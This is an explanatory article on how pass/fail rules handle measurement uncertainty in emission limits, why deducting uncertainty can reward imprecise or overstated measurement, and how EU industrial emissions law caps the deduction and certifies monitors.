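# When measurement uncertainty favors the regulated party: the incentive to measure badly, and how rules counter it

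## How can a pass/fail rule treat measurement uncertainty?

Many laws set a limit value, a number that some quantity may not exceed, such as the dust in a factory's exhaust gas, the speed of a car, or the mercury in waste water. No measurement is exact, so a result close to the limit value leaves doubt about which side of it the true value lies on. The authority needs what measurement specialists call a decision rule, a rule for handling that doubt. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, defines it as the agreed process for deciding conformity, including the part that uncertainty plays. The choice of rule matters most where the party that must stay within the limit also arranges the test, as industrial plants commonly do and as AI developers do when they test their own models for dangerous abilities.

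Suppose a plant's permit allows 10 milligrams of dust per cubic meter of exhaust gas (mg/m³), and a test gives 11, with an uncertainty of 15 percent of the reading, or 1.65. The numbers come from *Monitoring stack emissions*, government guidance for England and Wales, under which the regulator subtracts 1.65 from 11, gets 9.35, and treats the plant as approaching its limit but not breaching it. An authority that used the reading without adjustment would find a breach, as would one that added the uncertainty and got 12.65.

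Write x for the measured value, U for the uncertainty and L for the limit value. The three rules are then:

| Rule | The plant passes if | A reading of 11 | Highest reading that passes, if U is 15% of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction rule | x − U ≤ L | passes | 11.76 |
| Face-value rule | x ≤ L | fails | 10.00 |
| Addition rule | x + U ≤ L | fails | 8.70 |

The standard technical treatment is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) shares with seven other international bodies. It calls deduction "guarded rejection", face value "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", and addition "guarded acceptance". "Guarded" refers to a guard band, the range between the legal limit and the reading at which the verdict changes.

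### True values, errors and uncertainty

The true value is what a perfect measurement would have found, and the measured value is what the laboratory reports. Suppose the gas held 10.4 mg/m³ of dust during the test and the laboratory reported 11. The error is the difference, 0.6. Random error changes in size and sign from one test to the next, so averaging many tests shrinks it. Bias is the same in every test, so repeating the test does not reveal it. If the equipment always reads 0.2 too high, 0.2 of the error in this test was bias and 0.4 was random. The OIML guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant bias it knows about.

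In practice nobody knows the true value (10.4) or the error (0.6), so a laboratory can only estimate how far its results are likely to be from the truth. The standard uncertainty, u, is that estimate expressed as a standard deviation, here 0.825 mg/m³. Multiplying u by a coverage factor, k, gives the expanded uncertainty, U. The factor is usually 2, so U = 2 × 0.825 = 1.65 mg/m³. If errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the measured result plus or minus U, which is 9.35 to 12.65 mg/m³, has about a 95 percent chance of containing the true value.

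An error belongs to a single result and has a sign, whereas uncertainty is never negative and describes how well the laboratory knows the value being measured. A reading can therefore be exactly right and still have a U of 1.65.

The same arithmetic gives the odds that the plant in the example is over its limit. The limit is 1 mg/m³, or 1.21 standard uncertainties, below the reading, and a normal distribution puts about 89 percent of the probability above the limit. So the deduction rule passes the plant even though the odds are nearly eight to one that it is over its limit. This assumes that the inspector knows nothing else about the plant. A long record of readings near 7 would be a reason to doubt the reading of 11.

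### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when the true value is above the limit and the plant passes anyway. A false fail occurs when the true value is within the limit and the plant fails. OIML uses the terms false acceptance and false rejection, and calls their probabilities consumer's risk and producer's risk. Those names come from trade, where the buyer suffers if a bad item gets through inspection and the maker suffers if a good one does not. With a chimney, the people downwind are in the buyer's position. (The guide also lists "false positive" as a synonym for a false pass, which is the reverse of medical usage and a good reason to avoid the phrase.)

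How often each error happens depends on the rule and on how close the plant runs to its limit. The next table gives the chance of passing a single test when the limit is 10, U stays at 1.65, and measurement errors are normally distributed and unbiased.

| True value (mg/m³) | Deduction rule | Face-value rule | Addition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 (complies) | over 99.9% | 99% | 66% |
| 9.5 (complies) | 99.5% | 73% | 8% |
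| 10.5 (exceeds) | 92% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 12.0 (exceeds) | 34% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

The deduction rule makes false fails rare but allows more false passes, so a plant 20 percent over its limit still passes about a third of its tests. The addition rule makes false passes rare, but it fails a compliant plant at 9.5 more than nine times in ten. The face-value rule favors neither side and produces both errors, each with a probability that rises toward 50 percent as the plant nears the limit.

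Shifting the point at which a plant fails reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires more precise measurement, but the deduction rule gives an operator little reason to pay for it.

A face-value rule, used properly, accounts for uncertainty by capping it. Without a cap, a reading of 9.9 with an uncertainty of 8 would pass against a limit of 10, though it would be almost no evidence of compliance. Authorities that take readings at face value therefore usually also require the uncertainty, U, to stay below an agreed maximum. When inspectors verify measuring instruments, for instance, one accepted criterion is that U may be at most a third of the error the instrument is allowed. OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal metrology* (2017) describes shared risk as an agreement that neither party gains or loses from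 the uncertainty. Such an agreement makes sense only while the uncertainty is small. UKAS holds that simple acceptance on its own is not a valid decision rule.

A rule can also have more than two verdicts. The European Commission's *Reference Document on the General Principles of Monitoring* (2003) sorted results into compliant, borderline and non-compliant zones, and 11 ± 1.65 against a limit of 10 is borderline. For such cases, *Use of Self-Monitoring and Reporting of Air Emissions on Compliance Assurance* (Garcia, Ruggeri and Grácio, 2024), a report for the network of European environmental authorities, recommends negotiation, in which the operator investigates the cause, draws up a timetable for improvements and takes extra measurements in the meantime. A middle zone is useful for deciding whom to inspect next, but it does not settle whether to impose a fine, because that decision has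 to treat a borderline result as either a breach or not a breach.

The *JRC Reference Report on Monitoring of Emissions to Air and Water* (Brinkmann, Both and colleagues, 2018) replaced the EU's 2003 guidance but left out compliance assessment. In *Article 15a of the IED 2.0* (2024), a letter about the revised Industrial Emissions Directive, the European Commission noted that approaches to compliance assessment still differed and outlined a common method that subtracts the expanded uncertainty.

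### Why a regulator might deduct

According to OIML, authorities often choose the deduction rule when they want clear evidence of an exceedance before they act against someone. The guide's example is a speeding ticket. A police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent of the reading, the speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be 99.9 percent sure before they issue a ticket that may end in court. For a normal distribution, that level of confidence requires a margin of 3.09 standard uncertainties, so the lowest speed that earns a ticket is 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. A driver clocked at 105 km/h gets no ticket, even though the probability that the driver was speeding is about 99 percent.

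Emission limits are also enforced in court. Garcia and colleagues want authorities to use operators' monitoring data as evidence in prosecutions, and note that under present EU law the burden of proof in practice falls on the inspectors. A prosecutor with a reading of 11 ± 1.65 is in a weak position, because the defense can point out that the laboratory's own interval extends down to 9.35.

The size of the deduction sets the standard of proof. Subtracting a U with 95 percent coverage requires about 97.7 percent confidence that the plant is over the limit, because the remaining 5 percent is split between the two ends of the interval and the plant would be within the limit only if the true value lay beyond the low end. Other rules require a different level of confidence. In OIML's example of a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals, the threshold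 is 2.00 µg/L and the laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37 µg/L, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence.

The other reason for the deduction rule is fairness to operators who comply. A plant with a true value of 9.5 is within its limit, but if results were taken at face value, measurement noise would make it fail 27 percent of its tests. With four independent tests a year, its chance of at least one false fail would be 72 percent. The deduction rule cuts that chance to about 2 percent. Without the rule, the operator would have to run the plant well below the legal limit to be safe from sanctions, in effect meeting a stricter limit than the one in the permit.

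These arguments are good but limited. The need for proof justifies caution before a punishment, but not inaction. In the nandrolone example, a suspect sample leads to a confirmatory test, and 95 percent confidence is ample to justify that step; a lower figure might do. Fairness also matters for the people living near a plant. If its operator can pass with a reading of 11.76, they do not quite have the protection that a limit of 10 appears to provide. A legislature could allow for this by setting a lower limit, but to choose it well it would have to know in advance how much uncertainty each plant would deduct.

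There is also a difference between the driver and the plant that the arithmetic does not show. The police own the radar.

### Who measures, who states the uncertainty, who bears it

Any such test has three separate roles: taking the measurement, stating its uncertainty, and bearing that uncertainty. Whoever bears the uncertainty loses when a result is too close to the limit to be conclusive. The decision rule settles only who bears it. The regulator, and through it the public, bears it under the deduction rule, the regulated party bears it under the addition rule, and the two sides share it under the face-value rule.

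With speeding, the police fill all three roles. They run the radar, are responsible for its accuracy, and let drivers go when the reading is too close to the limit. If they want to catch more speeders, they can buy a more accurate radar, which shrinks the guard band.

In emissions monitoring, by contrast, operators are responsible for the measurements, because authorities oversee thousands of installations and lack the staff to test them all. Garcia and colleagues surveyed 31 experts in 12 countries and found that in most of those countries the operator hires an accredited outside laboratory for periodic tests. Operators usually either may not run these tests themselves or need an accredited in-house laboratory and special permission from the ministry to do so. Operators commonly do continuous monitoring themselves, with an instrument fixed in the stack, and an outside laboratory checks that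 the instrument reads correctly.

The laboratory that takes the sample generally also states the uncertainty. Regulators in England and Wales normally use the figure reported by the organization that did the monitoring for the operator, up to a maximum. Dutch authorities also subtract the uncertainty that the laboratory reports, up to a maximum. Most Dutch laboratories include a compliance assessment in their report, which the authority then checks. One contractor, working for a client with a stake in the outcome, can therefore supply the measurement, its uncertainty and the first assessment of compliance.

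None of this means that the laboratories cheat. Their accreditation requires outside audits and comparison tests against other laboratories. Dutch operators of combustion plants must give two weeks' notice of a periodic test so that an inspector can attend, and German authorities occasionally commission a measurement of their own. Garcia and colleagues would like authorities everywhere to be able to send a laboratory unannounced, with the operator paying if it finds an infringement. They worry mostly about the sample, for example whether the plant was running at full capacity on the day of the test, and they see a conflict of interest wherever only the operator can vouch for that.

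The stated uncertainty, U, deserves the same suspicion because the operator chooses and pays the laboratory that calculates it, and the deduction rule subtracts all of U from the operator's result.

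## Why does deducting uncertainty reward imprecise measurement?

A larger U raises the highest reading that can pass. But if U is reported honestly, a larger U also means that the readings scatter more, so more of them are too high. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the plant's true level is above or below the limit.

Let m be the plant's true level and L the limit value. Suppose that measurement errors are unbiased and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the laboratory knows s and states U = ks. The plant passes when the reading is no higher than L + ks. That point lies (L + ks − m)/s standard deviations above the true level, so the probability of passing is

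P = Φ((L − m)/s + k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is z or less. With a limit of 100 and k = 1.96, the exact factor for 95 percent coverage, the chances are as follows. Setting k to 0 gives the face-value rule.

| s | Deduction rule, m = 95 | Deduction rule, m = 115 | Face-value rule, m = 95 | Face-value rule, m = 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
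| 5 | 99.8% | 15% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 68% | 69% | 7% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 89% | 60% | 23% |

Under the deduction rule, the plant at 115 passes 15 percent of its tests with a good instrument and 89 percent with a bad one. The plant at 95 passes slightly less often with the bad instrument. In the formula, s appears only as the divisor of L − m. Above the limit that difference is negative, so a larger s brings the fraction closer to zero and raises P. Below the limit the fraction is positive, and P falls as s grows. Real noise therefore helps only plants above the limit. A plant exactly at the limit passes 97.5 percent of the time with any instrument, and as s grows, every other plant's pass rate approaches that figure, so a very noisy test passes nearly every plant and gives almost no information about any of them.

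Noise also helps a violator under the face-value rule, but much less. In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) studied selection by a cutoff, such as admitting applicants whose scores exceed a set mark. They found that if the cutoff is fixed and values and errors are normally distributed, the selection rate approaches one half as noise grows. They also found that the total harm from wrong decisions, with each weighted by how far the true value was from the cutoff, never falls as noise grows, because enlarging the same error can create new mistakes but cannot correct old ones. At face value, then, noise can bring the plant at 115 close to an even chance of passing, but no further. The deduction rule raises the cutoff by 1.96s, which raises the same plant's chance to 89 percent.

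The effect on operators who comply may matter more, since there are presumably more of them. If a plant at 95 switches from an instrument with s = 20 to one with s = 5, its chance of passing under the face-value rule rises from 60 to 84 percent, which is a good reason to buy the better instrument. Under the deduction rule, it rises only from 98.6 to 99.8 percent.

Few operators know their true level exactly, and this strengthens the incentive to measure imprecisely. Suppose an operator has to choose an instrument now and expects to be at either 95 or 115 on the day of the test. The noisy instrument lowers the chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points at 95 and raises it by 74 points at 115. An operator who cares only about passing should prefer the noisy instrument if the chance of being at 115 exceeds about 1.6 percent.

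The gain from a noisy instrument is limited. An operator who wants to pass 95 percent of tests can run at L + 0.315s, which is 101.6 with the good instrument and 106.3 with the noisy one. Most of the benefit goes to plants that are well above the limit and willing to risk failing, and repeated tests increase that risk. The plant at 115 has a 62 percent chance of passing four independent tests in a row with the noisy instrument, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance with the good one. If the authority averaged 16 readings with independent errors and deducted only the uncertainty of the average, the effective s would fall from 20 to 5, and the noisy instrument would lose its advantage.

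Speziale and Robinson (2022), writing in Envirotech Online, argue that if a laboratory's uncertainty were 50 percent of the emission limit value, the plant would find it easier to comply than with a more precise method, which could lead operators to prefer poor laboratories to good ones. Robinson is a scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Their argument is theoretical and cites no cases. One remedy they mention is a cap of, say, 10 percent of the limit value, and EU law contains caps of this kind. They add that the problem is worse when the stated uncertainty is an overly conservative estimate, which is a separate issue from the instrument being imprecise.

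### Noise, overstatement and bias

The formula above assumes that the laboratory states exactly the uncertainty it has. Dropping that assumption, and allowing for a bias b (negative if the equipment reads low), gives

P = Φ((L − m − b + U)/s)

Here U is whatever the laboratory states, and s is how much the readings really scatter. The limit is again 100.

| Measurement | s | Stated U | Bias | Passes at m = 95 | Passes at m = 115 |
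|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, U correct | 5 | 9.8 | 0 | 99.8% | 15% |
| Noisy, U correct | 20 | 39.2 | 0 | 98.6% | 89% |
| Noisy, U understated | 20 | 9.8 | 0 | 77% | 40% |
| Precise, U overstated | 5 | 39.2 | 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Precise, U correct for the scatter, reads low | 5 | 9.8 | −10 | over 99.9% | 83% |

At both levels, overstating U helps a plant more than real noise does, because it raises the cutoff without adding scatter. This improves every plant's chance of passing, whether or not the plant complies. An operator who wants to pass 95 percent of tests could run at 131 with the precise instrument and the inflated U, but only at 106 if the uncertainty were real.

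A laboratory can overstate U without being dishonest. Laboratories build up U from a list of error sources, several of which they have to estimate by judgment. *Uncertainty of measurement*, guidance from the British food research organization Campden BRI, notes that different people can arrive at different but reasonable values for the same performance. A laboratory that picks the cautious end of the reasonable range at every step will end up with a large U. The basis for U is weaker still for the automated measuring systems (AMS) that monitor stacks continuously. Envirotech Online's *Improving uncertainty values for AMS results* describes a 2023 talk by Robinson on why their results still lack proper uncertainty values.

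Bias is harder to catch, because a U calculated from the scatter of repeat readings leaves it out. If a meter always reads 10 too low, a plant at 115 looks the same as a properly measured plant at 105. A laboratory can widen U to allow for a possible bias, and Speziale and Robinson say it should do so when the permit leaves the choice of standard method open. Different standard methods can give systematically different results for the same pollutant. Widening U is sound metrology, but under the deduction rule, an operator free to choose could take the method that tends to read low and still deduct an allowance for the spread between methods.

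Noise can also turn into bias. Laboratories calibrate a continuous instrument by comparing it with a reference method, and Speziale and Robinson list calibration against a poorly performing reference method as one source of uncertainty. Because 15 comparison measurements fix the calibration for three years, any net error in them affects every reading until the next calibration.

### A percentage of the limit or of the reading

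Laboratories and regulators usually express U as a percentage, and the highest passing reading depends on whether it is a percentage of the limit or of the reading. If U is 20 percent of the limit L, the highest passing reading is L + 0.2L, or 1.2 times the limit. If U is 20 percent of the reading, a reading x passes when x − 0.2x ≤ L, so the highest passing reading is L/0.8, or 1.25 times the limit.

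That difference is small, but it grows quickly as U increases. The cutoff is 1.4 times the limit if U is 40 percent of the limit, but L/0.6, or 1.67 times the limit, if U is 40 percent of the reading, because a higher reading then gets a larger deduction. At 50 percent of the reading, a plant passes with a result of double the limit. With a limit of 100, a plant with a true level of 150 and a real standard deviation of 20 passes 31 percent of its tests if U is 40 percent of the limit and 80 percent if U is 40 percent of each reading.

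CEN's *Requirements for maximum measurement uncertainty in continuous emission measurement (AMS)* (2022), a comparison of national rules by the European standards body, includes some maximums defined as percentages of the measured value and others defined as percentages of a reference value. Two countries can therefore set the same percentage but allow quite different readings.

### Economic models of tests that an interested party controls

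Economists have studied the general problem, in which one side designs or pays for a test and the other side acts on the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows how the investigation worked and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases, but the prosecutor can get more with an imperfect one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent, and the judge convicts all 60 because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

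The prosecutor gains by choosing what the test can distinguish, even though nobody lies and the judge reasons correctly. The model requires that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once it exists, and that the judge can work out how strongly a result from this particular test supports a conclusion.

An operator under the deduction rule is in a stronger position than the prosecutor, who needs an investigation that reveals something because the judge acquits if there is no evidence. The operator passes if the result is uninformative. An operator above the limit therefore does best with a test that reveals nothing, just as a prosecutor would want no investigation if the judge convicted by default. The judge can also trust a weak investigation less, whereas an inspector bound by the deduction rule has to deduct more for a weak measurement. Models of this kind usually let the interested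 party choose any test. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) extends them to cases where law or regulation sets a minimum amount of information, as a cap on U does.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, examine a company that pays for research on its own product, with drug trials as the main application. The results are public, but the company decides when to stop. It earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad, so it values evidence only as a means of persuasion. If research costs nothing and delay does not matter, a company in control gets every good product approved, but also too many harmful ones. An evaluator who can commit in advance to a standard of proof avoids both rejecting good products and approving harmful ones.

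Research costs change that ranking. Because the evaluator does not pay for the research, it demands too much, and the company gives up on some good products that more research would have supported. If costs are high enough, society does better by leaving the company in control. A similar problem could arise if regulators tried to fix the deduction rule by requiring the best possible measurement everywhere. The parallel is loose, because a drug company can abandon a trial but a running plant cannot decline its periodic test. A drug also stays off the market until the evidence is good enough, whereas the deduction rule favors the plant when the evidence is uncertain.

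*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) treats the test as a deterrent. A firm knows whether its product works, pays c to run a trial and gains b if the regulator approves. If a useless product has a probability α of passing, a firm that tests one makes αb − c on average, so it can expect to lose money if the regulator keeps α below c/b. A later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), puts c/b at around 15 percent for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes a drug's approval. The argument assumes a well-informed, risk-neutral firm, credible data, and a regulator who knows the cost of the trial and the value of approval.

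Tetenov also considers firms that can choose how precise their evidence will be. The deterrent still works if the permitted α depends on how much the firm spends, with a stricter test for a cheaper trial. The deduction rule does the reverse by giving cheap, noisy evidence a larger allowance. A plant just over the limit has a 97.5 percent chance of passing, so the cost of a test would deter it only if that cost were almost as high as the value of a pass.

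Plants have to be tested anyway, so their deterrent is the penalty for failing. If exceeding the limit saves an operator G between one test and the next, and failing costs a fine F, the fine deters only when (1 − P)F is greater than G. For the plant at 115, F must exceed about 1.2 times G if s = 5 and about 8.8 times G if s = 20. An authority that tolerates the noisier measurement would need a fine more than seven times as high for the same deterrence.

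According to *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a regulator who ignores the applicant's profit motive risks attracting many bluffs, such as drug companies submitting products that do not work. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies this concern to AI models, using the example of a test for whether a model uses a sensitive attribute that the rules exclude. Ideally, such a test would keep developers with non-compliant models from entering the market.

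Choosing a sample size is the closest match to choosing an instrument, since a small sample gives a noisy measurement. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models firms that choose how many subjects to include in a trial, within limits set by the regulator. The paper proves that if a firm with a product worse than the existing standard applies at all, it always does best with the smallest permitted sample. Suppose a product works in 45 percent of patients, the standard is 50 percent, and the test uses the usual 5 percent significance level. Under the model's normal approximation, the product passes about 1.6 percent of the time with 25 patients and about 0.01 percent of the time with 400. A small trial also costs less. Because the burden of proof here is on the firm, noise gives it only a slim chance of passing, whereas under the deduction rule noise would make a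 pass likely.

### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Hossain and colleagues note that falsifying drug trial results exposes a firm to serious legal and reputational risk, but firms are free to decide how large a trial to run. The law professor Wendy Wagner found a similar pattern in American environmental law, and argues in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that companies often do best by never researching the harm they cause.

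Part of her explanation draws on earlier work by Mary Lyndon on toxic products. Safety research is expensive and rarely conclusive. Customers cannot check a company's claims about long-term safety, so they do not reward it for doing the research. Bad results also hurt a company more than good results help it. A clean result in rats rules out only a few kinds of harm under one kind of exposure, while a finding of cancer damages the product at once.

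Liability adds to this, because victims who sue generally have to prove that the company's product or pollution caused their injury, and the company's own research may be the evidence they lack. Wagner gives the example of A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. When the device had been on sale for nearly three years, the company's project coordinator wrote that it was about time to collect data on how the uterine environment affected it. The company did commission some studies, and a Kansas court later awarded punitive damages partly on evidence that the company had dropped or concealed those with unfavorable results. A company that never runs such studies has no unfavorable results to conceal, so it faces much less legal risk.

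A plant operator usually cannot go that far, because the permit requires a test. But a very imprecise test has nearly the same effect, because it meets the requirement but gives a result too uncertain to prove a breach. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) proposes that tort law require companies to investigate what they have deliberately left unknown, as well as to disclose what they know.

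### Reasons to measure well anyway

Besides using emissions data to pass the test, an operator can use a continuous monitor to help run the plant, since it can show when a filter is failing or when the gas needs more of a cleaning chemical. With s = 5, the difference between 95 and 115 is four standard deviations, and a single reading will usually reveal it. With s = 20, it is only one standard deviation, and staff reacting to single readings will often waste chemicals when the plant is running well or miss a problem when it isn't. For a large plant, these mistakes could easily cost more than a good instrument.

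Liability can also encourage good measurement. If an operator is accused of harming its neighbors, a reading of 80 ± 10 is much better evidence that it stayed within its limit than 80 ± 40. Wagner's argument applies mainly to firms that expect unfavorable results, since a firm that expects favorable ones has reason to measure precisely. Regulators, lenders and neighbors may therefore infer that a firm that avoids precise measurement expects unfavorable results.

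The market for laboratory work may push the same way. Campden BRI cites research from 2010 suggesting that clients are more likely than not to choose laboratories with a narrower stated uncertainty, the opposite of what Speziale and Robinson fear. Both claims can be true, because Campden BRI serves the food industry, where many clients want a reliable result rather than a larger deduction. But a small stated U does not guarantee good measurement, since a laboratory can get one by leaving out sources of error. A compliant operator who hired such a laboratory could get noisy readings and too small a deduction, like the plant in the table that passes only 77 percent of its tests at a true level of 95.

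Most of these considerations discourage operators from actually measuring imprecisely. They do much less to discourage overstating U, because an operator with a good instrument can still run the plant on precise readings and use the overstated U only in the report to the authority.

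## How does EU industrial emissions law cap the uncertainty it deducts?

EU law caps the uncertainty that can be deducted from the emission readings of power stations and waste incinerators. Without a cap, operators could subtract whatever uncertainty their laboratories stated, and the deduction rule would hardly restrain them. The caps are in the Industrial Emissions Directive, formally *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). Annex V covers large combustion plants, such as boilers and gas turbines with a rated heat input of at least 50 megawatts (MW), and Annex VI covers waste incinerators. Both annexes subtract uncertainty from the readings of continuous monitors and cap it at a percentage of the emission limit value. The 2024 revision of the directive did not change these percentages.

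| Pollutant | Cap, combustion plants | Cap, waste incinerators | Incinerator's daily limit (mg/m³) | Largest deduction at that limit (mg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide (CO) | 10% | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Sulfur dioxide (SO₂) | 20% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Nitrogen oxides (NOx) | 20% | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Dust | 30% | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Organic carbon | none | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Hydrogen chloride (HCl) | none | 40% | 10 | 4 |
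| Hydrogen fluoride (HF) | none | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |

The NOx limit in the table applies to new incinerators and larger existing ones. The directive expresses the caps as 95 percent confidence intervals, which Brinkmann and colleagues equate with the expanded uncertainty, U, at k = 1.96.

Because the caps are percentages of the limit, the largest deduction is a fixed number of milligrams, however high the reading. This removes much of the advantage a plant could gain from a noisy instrument. With a limit of 100 and a U of at most 20, the standard deviation can be no more than 10.2. The plant with a true level of 115 then passes at most 69 percent of its tests, compared with 89 percent when the standard deviation was 20.

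The caps apply only to continuous monitors. Combustion plants below 100 MW may instead test every six months, and Annex V leaves national authorities to decide how to judge the results. Incinerators measure most heavy metals and dioxins by occasional sampling, for which Annex VI sets neither a cap nor a deduction.

### From raw signal to verdict

Take a coal-fired plant of 200 MW, for which Annex V sets a NOx limit of 200 mg/m³. Its analyzer responds to changes in the gas within seconds or minutes, and a data system averages the signal over an hour (at an incinerator, over half an hour). The Irish Environmental Protection Agency's *Air Guidance Note on the Implementation of I.S. EN 14181 (AG3)* (2021) gives the order of the steps that follow. With invented readings, they look like this:

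1. The analyzer, which dries the gas before measuring it, reports an hourly average of 105 parts per million. A calibration formula, derived from a comparison with a reference method, turns this into 107.2.
2. The data system converts the result to a mass. One part per million of NOx counts as 2.052 mg/m³, which gives 220 mg/m³.
3. The system corrects this figure to reference conditions, meaning dry gas at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure with a standard oxygen content, which for coal is 6 percent. The gas in the stack contains 7.25 percent oxygen, so the corrected figure is 220 × (21 − 6)/(21 − 7.25) = 240 mg/m³.
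4. The system subtracts U, here 20 percent of the limit, or 40 mg/m³. The result, 200, is the validated hourly average.
5. The system combines the validated hours into daily and monthly averages and compares them with the limit.

A reading of 240 therefore counts as 200, and the plant complies. Authorities disagree over whether a plant may subtract the full cap or only its monitor's actual uncertainty, when that is smaller. The examples here subtract the full cap.

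Without the oxygen correction, an operator could lower the concentration by blowing air into the stack. But the correction also introduces the oxygen meter's errors, which the cap on U has to cover too. If the oxygen meter reads 0.3 percentage points too high, the corrected NOx figure rises by about 2 percent when the gas contains 7.25 percent oxygen, and by about 5 percent when it contains 15 percent.

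Subtracting a fixed amount from a low reading can give a negative number. Brinkmann and colleagues report that Austria's rules for boilers and gas turbines set such values to zero. Under such a rule, an incinerator that deducts 3 mg/m³ for dust would record zero for every half hour with a reading below 3 mg/m³. Its validated figures would be good enough for checking compliance but a poor guide to its actual emissions.

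### Allowances on top of the deduction

Annex V sets three conditions for a combustion plant, all of which use validated averages. For the NOx limit of 200 they are:

| Condition | Highest validated value (mg/m³) | Highest reading before the deduction (mg/m³) | Reading as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every monthly average within the limit | 200 | 240 | 120% |
| Every daily average within 110% of the limit | 220 | 260 | 130% |
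| 95% of the year's hourly averages within 200% of the limit | 400 | 440 | 220% |

The 110 and 200 percent limits presumably allow for real fluctuations in emissions, since a fault or a bad batch of fuel can raise the average for an hour or a day without much effect on the month. They are separate from the deduction for measurement uncertainty, which adds further leeway. In a plant that runs 8,000 hours a year, 400 hours have no hourly limit, although they still count toward the daily and monthly averages. Start-up and shut-down hours are excluded entirely.

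Incinerators get less room because their validated daily averages must stay within 100 percent of the limit, so the highest daily NOx reading that passes is 240 mg/m³ instead of 260. An incinerator can meet the half-hourly limits by keeping either all of its half-hourly averages within 400 mg/m³ or 97 percent of them within 200. The deduction is 40 mg/m³ in both cases because the cap is a percentage of the daily limit, which makes it only 10 percent of the 400 limit.

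Over a whole year, the monthly condition matters most for a combustion plant. A plant whose monitor read 240 in every hour of the year would meet all three conditions. If those readings were right and the plant released 400,000 m³ of gas an hour for 8,000 hours, it would emit 128 tonnes more NOx than a plant running exactly at the limit.

So large a deduction from a monthly average is hard to justify. If the errors in a month's roughly 720 hours were independent, averaging would shrink a U of 40 to 40/√720, or about 1.5. Deducting 40 is right only if the error is the same in every hour, as it would be if the calibration were off. Real monitors have errors of both kinds, so the uncertainty of a monthly average lies between 1.5 and 40. The annexes subtract the hourly figure before averaging, which treats all of the error as constant. Dutch rules for periodic tests instead treat the errors as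 independent. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the rules divide U by √n before subtracting it from the average of n measurements, so with three measurements, a U of 40 becomes 23.

### Certification

A cap works only if someone checks that monitors stay within it. The directive requires plants to follow European standards where they exist, and two of these set out most of the checks. EN 15267-3 covers the certification of new instruments, and EN 14181, CEN's *Stationary source emissions*, covers instruments after installation. Together they provide three quality assurance levels (QAL1, QAL2 and QAL3) and an annual surveillance test.

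For QAL1 certification, a test laboratory examines a model of instrument and combines the uncertainty from sources such as temperature, supply voltage and interference from other gases. Under EN 15267-3, the total must be at least 25 percent below the cap. For NOx, where the cap is 20 percent of the emission limit, the instrument's uncertainty may therefore be at most 15 percent, or 30 mg/m³ at a limit of 200 mg/m³. The margin is for errors that depend on the installation, including those of the oxygen and moisture meters. Because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, an instrument with a U of 30 mg/m³ leaves √(40² − 30²), or about 26 mg/m³, for all other sources, rather than 10 mg/m³.

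The certified measuring range also matters, because certificates usually express errors as percentages of it. The English guidance, *Monitoring stack emissions*, gives the example of an instrument where other gases may shift the reading by up to 4 percent of the range. That is 3 mg/m³ on a range of 0 to 75 mg/m³, but 8 mg/m³ on a range of 0 to 200 mg/m³. The certified range may therefore extend to at most 1.5 times the daily limit for incinerators and 2.5 times for combustion plants.

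Certification applies to a model of monitor. Even a good model can perform badly in a particular chimney if the probe is in the wrong place or the sampling line leaks, so QAL2 tests the monitor after it is installed.

### The QAL2 variability test

The operator hires an accredited laboratory, which measures the same gas as the monitor at the same time, using the reference method. The test then goes as follows:

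1. The laboratory collects at least 15 pairs of readings, spread over at least three days within a period of four weeks. Each measurement lasts at least half an hour.
2. It fits a straight line, y = a + bx, where x is the monitor's raw signal and y the reference result. This is the calibration formula that the data system will use from then on.
3. It corrects both sets of results to reference conditions and calculates the difference, D, between the reference result and the calibrated monitor for each pair.
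4. It calculates the standard deviation of the n differences around their mean, D̄: s_D = √[Σ(D − D̄)²/(n − 1)].
5. It turns the cap into a standard deviation by dividing by 1.96: σ₀ = pL/1.96, where p is the cap as a fraction and L the limit.
6. The monitor passes if s_D ≤ k_v × σ₀. The factor k_v depends on the number of pairs. For 15 pairs it is 0.976, the value given by Speziale (2019), in *Puzzle piece 4*, a presentation for the European association of waste-to-energy operators.

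For NOx with a limit of 200 mg/m³, σ₀ is 40/1.96 = 20.4 mg/m³, and the largest s_D that passes is 19.9. Suppose the 15 differences, in mg/m³, are 12, −8, 5, −15, 20, −3, −11, 9, 2, −18, 14, −6, 7, −10 and 2. Their mean is zero and their squares add up to 1,782, so s_D = √(1,782/14) = 11.3, and the monitor passes because this is well below 19.9.

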